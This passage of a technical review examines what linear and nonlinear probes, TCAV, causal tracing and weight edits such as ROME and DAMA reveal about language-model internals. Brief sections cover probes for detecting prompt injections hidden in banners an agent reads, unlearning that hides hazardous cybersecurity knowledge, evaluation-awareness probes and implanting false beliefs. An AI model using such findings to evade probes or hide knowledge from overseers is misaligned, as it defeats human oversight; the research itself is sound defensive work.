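Palit and colleagues conclude that models represent concepts and generate text through separable mechanisms, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. They measured only the next token, and a representation of toxicity could still influence later words. They also did not remove random features for comparison. For toxicity, the set linked only to the next token had about 347 features and the probe-only set about 190, so general damage from removing more features may account for some of the changed tokens.

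Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe direction that did affect the output. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively, then removed a truth direction that they had computed without a penalty setting. This changed 18.1% of the model's true-or-false answers. To find out which SAE latents were responsible, they used the approximation

w·h ≈ Σ zᵢ (w·dᵢ)

where zᵢ is the activity of a latent and dᵢ its direction. They removed 16 latents at a time, chosen in different ways.

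| How they chose the 16 latents | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe and activity, through a fitted mask | 17.6% |
| High rank for both alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe alone | 6.1% |
| Gradient of the model's answer alone | 5.4% |
| At random | 0.8% |

The alignment ranking did badly because it left out the latent's activation, zᵢ, and a latent can point straight along the probe direction but rarely be active. A latent's share of the score depends on both alignment and activation, and latents chosen by this share had nearly the same effect as the whole direction. This is the most encouraging evidence for probe-based attribution, but it comes from one model, one layer and one SAE. The result also required the direction itself to have an effect.

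Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used attribution only to shortlist attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 150 copies of one symbol and 50 of another, or the reverse, and measured how the counts changed the model's preference between two answer words. They ranked the 384 heads by how much each head's direct contribution to that preference changed with the counts, and kept the top half. They then narrowed the list by removing heads from the model and by replacing heads' outputs with average outputs from the opposite condition. Removing the final sets of 1 to 12 heads eliminated 66% to 92% of the counts' effect on the preference. Removing eight heads chosen on symbolic prompts also lowered accuracy on questions about written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

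Li and colleagues note that a head's share may not match the effect of removing it, even though the residual stream is additive, because later layers may respond nonlinearly. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that a head that works only through a later MLP can have no direct share. But a head with a large share may seem unimportant when researchers remove it alone, because parallel paths compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also warns that ablation can underestimate a component's importance when later components make up for its loss. Removing several high-scoring heads together is therefore a fairer test than removing them one by one.

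### Does the concept affect the output?

A method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) asks about the concept instead of the components. Its concept vector v is usually an ordinary probe direction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced the method for image models, fits a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept, such as striped textures, from random examples. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score f, one computes for each picture x

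S(x) = ∇f(h(x))·v

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, so S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent influence. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes the usual significance test, which compares the score with the scores of random vectors.

S(x) should be computed with a pattern, meaning the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes, but a probe direction is a filter. Suppose stripes move the activation by (1, 1) and f = x₁ − x₂, so stripes have no effect on f. If the unrelated variation has a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, Fisher's discriminant gives v = (0.25, 1). S is then −0.75 for every picture and the TCAV score is 0, as if stripes always lowered the "zebra" output. Swapping the two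 variances gives v = (1, 0.25), S = 0.75 and a TCAV score of 1, although the network and the effect of stripes are the same. Using the mean difference, (1, 1), as v correctly gives S = 0 in both cases.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore propose pattern-based concept vectors, which in their experiments are mean differences. They tested these vectors on drawings of birds from ten classes. A single part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class, and all other parts were chosen at random. A network can classify these birds only by using the defining part, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested. The filters matched them on ResNet18 but gave scores closer to 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

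The choice of vector also mattered for removing a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset, which encouraged networks to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They then fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on S(x)², using a vector for the timestamp. They used a separate method to estimate how much each network relied on the part of the picture containing the timestamp.

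| Network | Reliance on the timestamp before | After, with filters | After, with a pattern | Accuracy on clean pictures, before and after using a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 62% | 54–60% | 26% | 82% → 80% |
| ResNet18 | 30% | 29% | 28% | 84% → 76% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 55% | 52% | 87% → 86% |

The large gain occurred only on VGG16. On ResNet18, the pattern hardly reduced the model's reliance on the timestamp. It raised accuracy on pictures with timestamps from 54% to 73% but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by eight percentage points. Filters still separated examples with and without the concept better than patterns did, and Pahde and colleagues suggest using filters to detect a concept.

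Even with a pattern, TCAV counts only the sign of S(x), so 0.001 counts as much as 100. In the stripes example, a tiny error in the estimated mean difference would make S either slightly positive for every picture, giving a TCAV score of 1, or slightly negative for every picture, giving a score of 0. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies counting only the sign as a source of large variance in the scores.

S(x) also measures only the effect of an infinitesimal change. Let x be the strength of the stripes and suppose the zebra score is 1 − r(1 − x), where r again replaces negative numbers with zero. The score rises with x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. For a picture with x = 3, the gradient is zero, so the stripes seem irrelevant. But removing them would lower the score from 1 to 0.

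Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates the effect of replacing one activation with another by multiplying the gradient by the difference between them. Its accuracy varies. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between these estimates and real patching on Llama-3.1-70B, and the two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the methods on two robot-control models. The correlation was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7, but for π0.5, the type of change with the largest estimated positive effect had a negative effect under real patching. Using gradients to find candidates takes little compute, but a claim that the concept changed the output needs the actual intervention.

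### How much of the activation does the concept account for?

A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the variation in activations a concept accounts for. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for another, while the rest vary widely with the sounds being spoken. A linear probe can identify the speaker perfectly from that coordinate, even though it accounts for almost none of the variation.

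Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure the variation directly by reversing the task. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict the activation from known features of the input, and they score it by

unexplained variance = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − μ‖²

where ĥ is the predicted activation and μ the average one. They then refit the probe without one group of features. The rise in unexplained variance is that group's contribution beyond what the remaining features can explain. This puts different concepts on one scale and takes account of correlations between them. The contributions need not add up to the total, however: if two groups contained identical information, removing either one would change nothing.

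They applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech model, with features for acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. At the best layer for each task, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. With the encoding probe, however, leaving out the speaker worsened predictions less than leaving out either the acoustic features or the speech sounds. In a version they had fine-tuned to recognise speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker. Ordinary probes still identified speech sounds there more accurately than guessing the most common one would, although the sounds accounted for a negligible part of the variation in those layers.

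The method also helps test whether probes for grammar merely detect words. In both BERT and wav2vec2, leaving out the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even when the probe still had a vector for each word, so grammar contributed something that those vectors could not explain linearly. Leaving out the word vectors raised the unexplained variance more, but that comparison is less reliable because the vectors had 100 coordinates. When Shen and colleagues compressed the vectors to 25 coordinates in wav2vec2, the vectors kept only 57% of their contribution, and with 10 coordinates they kept 29%. Comparing the same group of features across models is safer than ranking different groups.

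Shen and colleagues describe the encoding probe as observational, and the share of variance it attributes to a concept is little evidence of how much that concept affects the output. If later layers use only one direction, a concept that accounts for 1% of the variance can determine the output, while the other 99% has no effect.

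## Does a probe show where or how to edit a model?

An accurate linear probe can suggest a direction to use in an edit, but it does not show which weights to change. Information that a probe reads at layer 20 may have entered the residual stream at layer 5, and several components may have contributed to it. An edit also has to preserve the model's other behavior, and a probe for one concept does not measure damage to another.

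### How an edit differs from a push

An edit changes the model's weights, so it applies to every later input and to every copy of the edited model, whereas steering has an effect only while the researcher is adding the vector.

The two are closely related mathematically, as Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show for a rank-one update, which adds the product of two vectors to a matrix W. If o is the vector that enters the matrix, the new output is

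(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)b

The edited model adds b to the residual stream, scaled by a·o, which depends on the input. So b works like a steering vector, and a works like a linear probe without its constant. If a·o is close to zero on unrelated texts, the edit hardly affects them. This kind of edit therefore needs one vector for reading and another for writing, and a probe is fitted only for reading.

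### Removing a direction from the weights

Suppose a researcher wants to remove a sentiment direction u, of length 1, from a model. Each attention layer and each MLP ends with a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream. Weight projection replaces it with

W′ = (I − uuᵀ)W

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8) and suppose an MLP writes (2, 1) after a positive adjective. The part along u has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edited MLP writes (2, 1) − 2u = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u. This edit is a rank-one update with a = Wᵀu and b = −u. It computes how much the MLP would write along u and subtracts that amount.

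If the researcher does this to every matrix and constant that writes to the residual stream, including the token vectors, no activation has a component along u. This has the same effect as removing u at every layer and position while the model runs. In either case, a new probe may still read sentiment from other directions.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, used weight projection to reduce gender bias in LLaMA models. Their method, DAMA, finds the directions to remove without a probe. For prompts that invite a pronoun, they used gradient descent to find MLP outputs that would make the model produce "he", "she" or "they". They then identified the directions in the MLP's real outputs that correlated most strongly with these optimized outputs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they projected 256 directions out of the MLP output matrices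 in nine of the 32 layers.

To measure the result, they fitted the formula

P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype + a_f × factual gender + constant

to prompts about many different people. The word "lifeguard" has a male stereotype but no factual gender, while "king" is male by definition. A good edit should lower aₛ and leave a_f alone. The table also includes a later experiment by the same researchers.

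| Model | Edit | Effect of stereotype (aₛ) | Effect of factual gender (a_f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 0.235 | 0.320 |
| LLaMA 7B | DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3 8B | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 |

In LLaMA 7B, the edit removed the effect of stereotypes but also nearly all the effect of factual gender, which the model needs to choose the right pronoun for a king. Accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, so these tests did not reveal the loss.

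Some gender bias also remained after the edit. In a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the original model was 40.3 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that contradict it. After the edit, the gap was still 31.5 points. Limisiewicz and colleagues had left the attention layers and the earlier MLPs unchanged, so gender information could still reach the output through them.

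Projection damages correlated concepts because it removes everything that varies along a direction. If the directions for two concepts have a cosine similarity of 0.6, projecting out one shortens the other by 20%. Such overlap is much more likely with 256 directions.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, tried to avoid this damage with 2DAMA, which spares directions that correlate strongly with factual gender. They prove that 2DAMA leaves factual gender intact if the factual and stereotypical signals correlate with the activations along perpendicular directions and are independent of each other given the activation. They consider the independence condition unlikely to hold in real models. On Llama 3 8B, 2DAMA kept 63% of the effect of factual gender but also 53% of the effect of stereotypes, compared with 27% and 26% for DAMA. But on the pronoun test, 2DAMA reduced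 the gap from 36.8 points to 18.7, slightly more than DAMA, which reduced it to 20.3.

### Changing one fact

Projection changes how a model handles a concept in every text. To change a single fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, an edit should take effect only when the text is about that subject. ROME (rank-one model editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats the output matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns keys into values. A key is the vector that enters the matrix, and a value is the update that comes out. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the procedure is:

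1. Choose an MLP, run the model on text about the Space Needle, and save the key k at the last token of the name.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model output "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's normal output at that token.
3. Change the matrix so that it turns k into v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (k·C⁻¹k)

Here the matrix C measures how the coordinates of keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the output changes by (k′·C⁻¹k) / (k·C⁻¹k) times the change at k. Suppose C is the identity matrix and k = (1, 0). A key at (0, 1) gives the same output as before, but a key at (0.8, 0.6), perhaps for another Seattle landmark, gets 80% of the change. Multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces such spillover by giving less weight to directions along which keys commonly vary. Fisher's discriminant adjusts for covariance in the same way.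 The reading half of a ROME edit therefore resembles a probe, but it is built for one subject rather than a labelled concept.

A successful edit must also hold when someone rephrases the prompt, and it must leave similar subjects alone. An edit that makes the model place Paris outside France, for example, shouldn't change where it places Marseille. In the experiments that introduced ROME, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, changed every target fact but also made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about similar subjects.

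### Why the best layer to read need not be the best to edit

The place where a probe works best may not be the best place to edit. Suppose that for positive reviews, the MLP at layer 5 adds 2 along the sentiment direction, and the MLPs at layers 10 and 15 each add 1. If nothing else changes, a probe works best after layer 15, where the total is 4. Projecting the direction out of the layer 15 MLP's output lowers the total only to 3, so the probe still works and later layers can still use the information. Attention also moves information between tokens, so a probe at the end of a prompt may detect something copied from the subject's name, which is where ROME makes its edit.

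Researchers use causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact by changing its activations instead of probing them. They add noise to the subject's token vectors, which in one example lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy activations from a normal run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used this method to argue that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, and treated ROME's success in editing those layers as confirmation.

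Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing results with editing success for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

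Those percentages make tracing look worse than they should, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, so there was little left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name is important.

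That experiment did not involve probes, but one by Wang and Veitch did. They repeated an earlier experiment that used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and then steered those heads towards truthful answers. When they steered with mean-difference vectors, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones. They then trained a rank-one weight update for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and false answers. With these updates, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and trained one at a time, five matched the result of training all 1,024, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

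This result, for one concept in one 7-billion-parameter model, shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited location normally holds the concept. It doesn't show that random heads store truthfulness, because a trained update may work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Probe accuracy was useful for choosing heads when the steering vector came from the same activations as the probe, but not when gradient descent could find a better edit.

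Some later editing work has skipped localisation. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT2-XL, applied ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without causal tracing.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that the neurons involved in a fact generally represent concepts related to it. A fact can therefore be readable in individual neurons even though no single neuron or small group stores it.

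One neuron can also contribute to several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the writer of one of the Gospels. Deleting the neuron to weaken the model's recall of the first fact could also weaken its recall of the second.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This may partly explain why ROME works at so many layers. A fact with many contributors is hard to erase, but a ROME update only has to write a vector strong enough to outweigh the other contributions, which remain in the weights.

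### What a probe contributes to an edit

A linear probe's success in detecting a concept justifies trying an edit based on that concept, but the labelled examples used to train the probe are often more useful than its weight vector. They can be used to calculate the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Projecting out this difference usually removes more of the information that linear probes can detect than projecting out the probe direction does. The probe direction can also work in an edit. In the LLaMA2-7B experiment described at the start, adding a sentiment probe's direction to selected MLP weights made the model's replies more positive but somewhat reduced its general ability.

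A probe's accuracy does not show that the layer where it peaks is the right one to edit, that editing one direction is enough, or that the edit will leave other concepts intact. To find out, researchers have to try edits at several layers and test the edited models on new wordings and on related tasks where performance should not change. For a sentiment edit, those tasks might include recognising sarcasm in a review or summarising a negative review accurately.

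### Probes as a check on edits

Checking only a model's answers can miss knowledge that an edit has hidden. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A probe whose direction the edit removed can't detect what remains, so the check requires new probes fitted to the edited model's activations, preferably including some nonlinear ones.

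Implanting a fact in a model raises the question of whether the model represents it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a descendant of ROME called AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on thousands of synthetic documents that treat the fact as true.

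A truth probe was trained on 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted facts. It was then tested on the correct and implanted answers to questions about each fact, to count how often it classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false. Both prompting and document fine-tuning produced this reversal for most facts, but not for the most absurd ones.

But when another model argued against the implanted fact, prompted models often gave it up, while fine-tuned models mostly defended it. The probe may therefore have measured what the current context presents as true, which a prompt can change without changing what the model has learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combined the two methods by fine-tuning a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but the implanted beliefs still did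 not withstand repeated objections.

AlphaEdit did poorly in the behavioural tests. For example, an edited model might repeat part of an implanted story about how traders behave but not use the story when giving advice on a finance course. So a correct answer to the edited question is weak evidence that an edit has changed related answers.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 facts and then classified statements about the remaining one. Including implanted true facts made it harder for a probe to succeed just by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

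These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. Among those implanted by document fine-tuning, they missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. A probe trained on more than 59 facts might still find a direction that separates these events from real knowledge, so the researchers' term for them, "linearly indiscriminable", is too strong.

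Detection also doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of training, the probes detected more of the false ones, apparently by using traces of the synthetic documents. When they compared one of the probes with SAE latents, some of the closest matches responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words suggesting that something is normal. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected the documents' style.

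## What goes wrong when results from different probes are combined?

Two probe results can both be correct and still not support the conclusion people draw from combining them. Usually the results concern different labels, inputs or parts of the activation, and the difference is easy to miss because the concept has the same name in both.

### A failed lens and a successful nonlinear probe

In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe at layer 5 correctly predicted the next item for 91% of sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", while the logit lens got none right before layer 18. Billa took such delays as evidence that the model first encodes the answer nonlinearly.

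However, unlike the lens, Billa's probe was nonlinear and trained on the task. A trained linear probe also exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, so the lens's failure shows only that the activations are not aligned with the output layer. This is a much weaker claim than that the encoding is nonlinear.

The linear probe's success doesn't show that the answer is fully linearly encoded either. The nonlinear probe had to pick the right token from a vocabulary of about 256,000, while the linear probe only had to separate two groups, apparently the prompts with one chosen answer and all the others. For sequences, the chosen answer was "November", which was correct for 10 of 433 prompts, so a probe that never predicted it would have been 97.7% accurate. For arithmetic, never predicting the chosen answer gives about 88%, so a score above 93% is at least some evidence there.

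A fair comparison would train a linear correction on the same prompts, with the same tokens as targets. Billa's test of the tuned lens comes close, though Billa trained the lens on general web text. At layer 22, the lens raised accuracy on geography from 26.0% to 69.8%, so a linear correction removed much of the gap. A correction trained on geography prompts might do better.

Liu later borrowed Billa's scheme to explain why overthinking errors resisted steering, and reported a gap of 23 percentage points between "lens" accuracy (58.6%) and "MLP" accuracy (81.5%). But the "lens" figure came from a projection onto the mean difference, and the "MLP" figure came from a linear probe. Both methods are linear, so the gap is not evidence of nonlinear encoding. The two figures also measure different tasks, because the projection separated overthinking from other errors, while the probe separated it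 from correct answers.

### A readable variable and a direction that works

A direction that changes a model's behaviour may not encode the variable that a nonlinear probe reads from the same model. In the Othello model, the nonlinear probe read each disc's colour, but the vectors that changed the model's moves encoded "mine" and "yours". Pushing the representation of a disc towards "mine" makes the model treat it as black on Black's turns and white on White's.

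The same mistake is possible with Billa's sequences. The nonlinear probe read which item came next, while the steering vector only favoured "November" over all other answers. If the vector had changed the model's place in the sequence, the model should go on to write "December", but a test of one token can't show whether it does.

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied how well a probe's direction can repair errors. They gave Pythia models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, added distracting words and then asked for one name's task. When a linear probe's prediction differed from the model's answer, they pushed the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. They also tried pushing towards the correct answer, whatever the probe predicted.

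| Pythia-1.4B | Errors | Corrected with the probe's answer as target | Corrected with the right answer as target | Corrected with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 8,000 training steps | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 |
| After 143,000 training steps | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 |

In the middle columns, pushes towards the right answer already worked on 80% of errors at the earlier checkpoint. Much of the later improvement with the probe's targets may therefore come from the probe choosing better targets, rather than from the model coming to rely on these directions during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that they can't separate the two explanations from their totals, and that a successful repair does not show that the unmodified model uses the direction.

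The same pair of tests can give different results in different models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that probes were informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle text and images. Intervening along one direction worked in Chameleon-7B but had no selective effect in BAGEL.

Researchers should test several of a variable's consequences before concluding that a direction represents it. This means pushing the model's activations along the direction on both players' turns for an Othello disc, and checking the items that follow for a sequence.

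### Scores that are not on the same scale

A probe's score depends on the data, layer and token position as well as on the model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on four benchmarks. One probe had an AUROC of 0.931 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but scored below 0.5 on WildChat, a collection of user conversations. Its median over the four benchmarks was 0.485. The highest median of any probe was 0.661, so comparing the first probe's best score with that median would make the first probe look better, even though its own median was lower.

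Using one probe to compare checkpoints of a model can also mislead, because the probe can become outdated as the model trains. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on a model's activations and kept using it while the model underwent reinforcement learning on code. The probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an outdated probe.

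The result can also depend on the choice of baseline. On programs from two coding benchmarks, probes for a variable's final value beat guessing among all possible values by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7 in three of four models. Compared with guessing among the values that appeared in the prompt, the factor was only 0.9 to 1.2 across all four models. A probe can beat the first baseline just by detecting which values are in the prompt.

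To compare two probes, researchers should use the same examples, labels and baseline and change one thing at a time. When testing whether a nonlinear probe helps, they should train both probes on the same layer, tokens and amount of data. When studying how a representation changes during training, they have to refit the probe at every checkpoint.

### Agreement that comes from a shared cue

Agreement between two probes is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Lee and Kondor reported AUROCs of 0.952 and 0.926 for detecting toxicity with Qwen-3B and Mistral. Word counts alone reached 0.903, so the two results could agree largely because toxic texts contain similar words. Agreement between datasets has the same weakness. According to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, earlier datasets rarely separated evaluation from the usual format of benchmark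 questions, so a probe that detects only the format could score well on all of them.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) show how to look for such a cue. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads. For each of 80 web tasks, they added a banner with malicious instructions to one screenshot. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, distinguished these screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then changed the banner's content but kept its position, font and colour.

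| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Plain coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detected text in a banner. It ranked malicious instructions somewhat above harmless ones, so it may have picked up part of their meaning. But the test set had only 20 malicious banners, and the researchers wrote only five harmless instructions.

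They also hid instructions in the text that the agent reads, where the probes reached AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. Four numbers about each step, such as the prompt's length, gave an AUROC of 1.000. One of those numbers was the change in length from the clean version, which is zero for every clean step by design, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the probes than the score suggests. The probes also usually ranked harmless inserted text above malicious text, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362, which is a stronger reason to doubt them.

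The remedy is to test on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with 220 requests whose wording was misleading about the capabilities they required. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that used only the text. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a similar check on an activation oracle that read whether a model was going to answer "walk" or "drive". In eight cases, the activations came from text containing "drive" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" in five. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the oracle's answer tended to match the word in the surrounding text when only one of the two appeared there.

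### The final answer or the next word?

Researchers can also misinterpret real information that a probe detects. For example, a probe trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations during reasoning may partly detect the answer the model is about to mention. Reasoning often mentions several candidate answers, and the activation just before each mention has to help produce it. The probe's success therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model has already settled on an answer.

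Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished between the two possibilities using a synthetic reasoning task with several candidate answers. They selected texts in which the model reached the right answer but mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the activation just before the first wrong candidate. On these activations, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another of the same type to predict the final answer.

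Each probe compared the activation x with an embedding aₖ of each candidate, using the score

sₖ = (Ux)·(Vaₖ)

where the fitted matrices U and V reduce both vectors to four coordinates. The figures in brackets are the accuracies expected from guessing.

| Model | Next candidate mentioned | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

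The timing fits this result. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy for the final answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. A high score just before the answer appears is therefore poor evidence of when the model decided.

The model's activations may have contained information about its final answer despite the near-chance scores. Han and colleagues tested the probe's sensitivity by adding the right candidate's embedding to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, this raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen to 31.7%, so the probe would probably have detected a signal of that size and form. It could still have missed a weaker signal or one encoded along other directions.

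Han and colleagues found the reverse order when they studied Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, using an attention probe over all the preceding text. At layer 22, accuracy for the final answer was 62.8 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 23.0 points for the next option mentioned. The probe could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself.

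The two lifts do not measure information on the same scale. A model's final answer stays the same throughout a text, but the next candidate changes, which makes it harder to predict. The two experiments also used different tasks, models, probes and token positions. An attempt to vary the model and task separately failed because the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the synthetic task. Han and colleagues rightly did not treat this failure as evidence that the information was absent.

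They also tried two interventions on Qwen3.5-4B. In the first, they pushed layer-20 activations along the probe's gradient. They checked whether this method could work by applying it where the model was about to write its answer, but none of 400 answers changed. Applying it at earlier mentions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the code had some effect. But because the check failed, the experiment can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

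The second intervention replaced the whole layer-20 activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another candidate's name in the same text. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

These results do not establish that naming a candidate and deciding on an answer are separate processes. The whole activation just before a name must contain much of what the model needs to write it, so the 70.0% is not surprising. The model could also have recovered from one misplaced name by rereading the problem. Han and colleagues planned this test only after the steering check had failed, and they did not decide in advance how small a change in the final answer would count as no change.

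To test whether a model decides early, researchers should compare a probe for the final answer with a probe for the next candidate at the same token, each with its own baseline. Even if the final answer is readable at that token, only an intervention that passes its own check can show whether the model is already committed to it.

### Does a readable error show hidden knowledge?

Sometimes a probe finds the right answer in a model's activations even when the model's output is wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite work by Orgad and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues that reports such gaps in factual question answering. A common interpretation is that the model knows the answer but does not express it.

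Looking only at the model's errors makes this interpretation seem better supported than it is. Suppose a model and a probe each answer 80% of yes-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Each will then be right on 80% of the questions the other gets wrong.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a sharper counterexample. Let the right answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final activation R equal Z, and let the model's scores for the two answers be

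S = (0, Z − 2)

The scores are 0 and −2 when Z is 0, and 0 and −1 when Z is 1. The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe on R gives the right answer in all of those cases. But the second score also reveals Z perfectly, so no information about Z was lost between the activation and the scores. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every mistake.

The fair comparison is therefore between a decoder of the activation and a decoder of the scores. With ideal decoders, the difference in log loss would be

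H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

which is the information about the answer that the activation holds but the scores do not. In the counterexample, it is zero.

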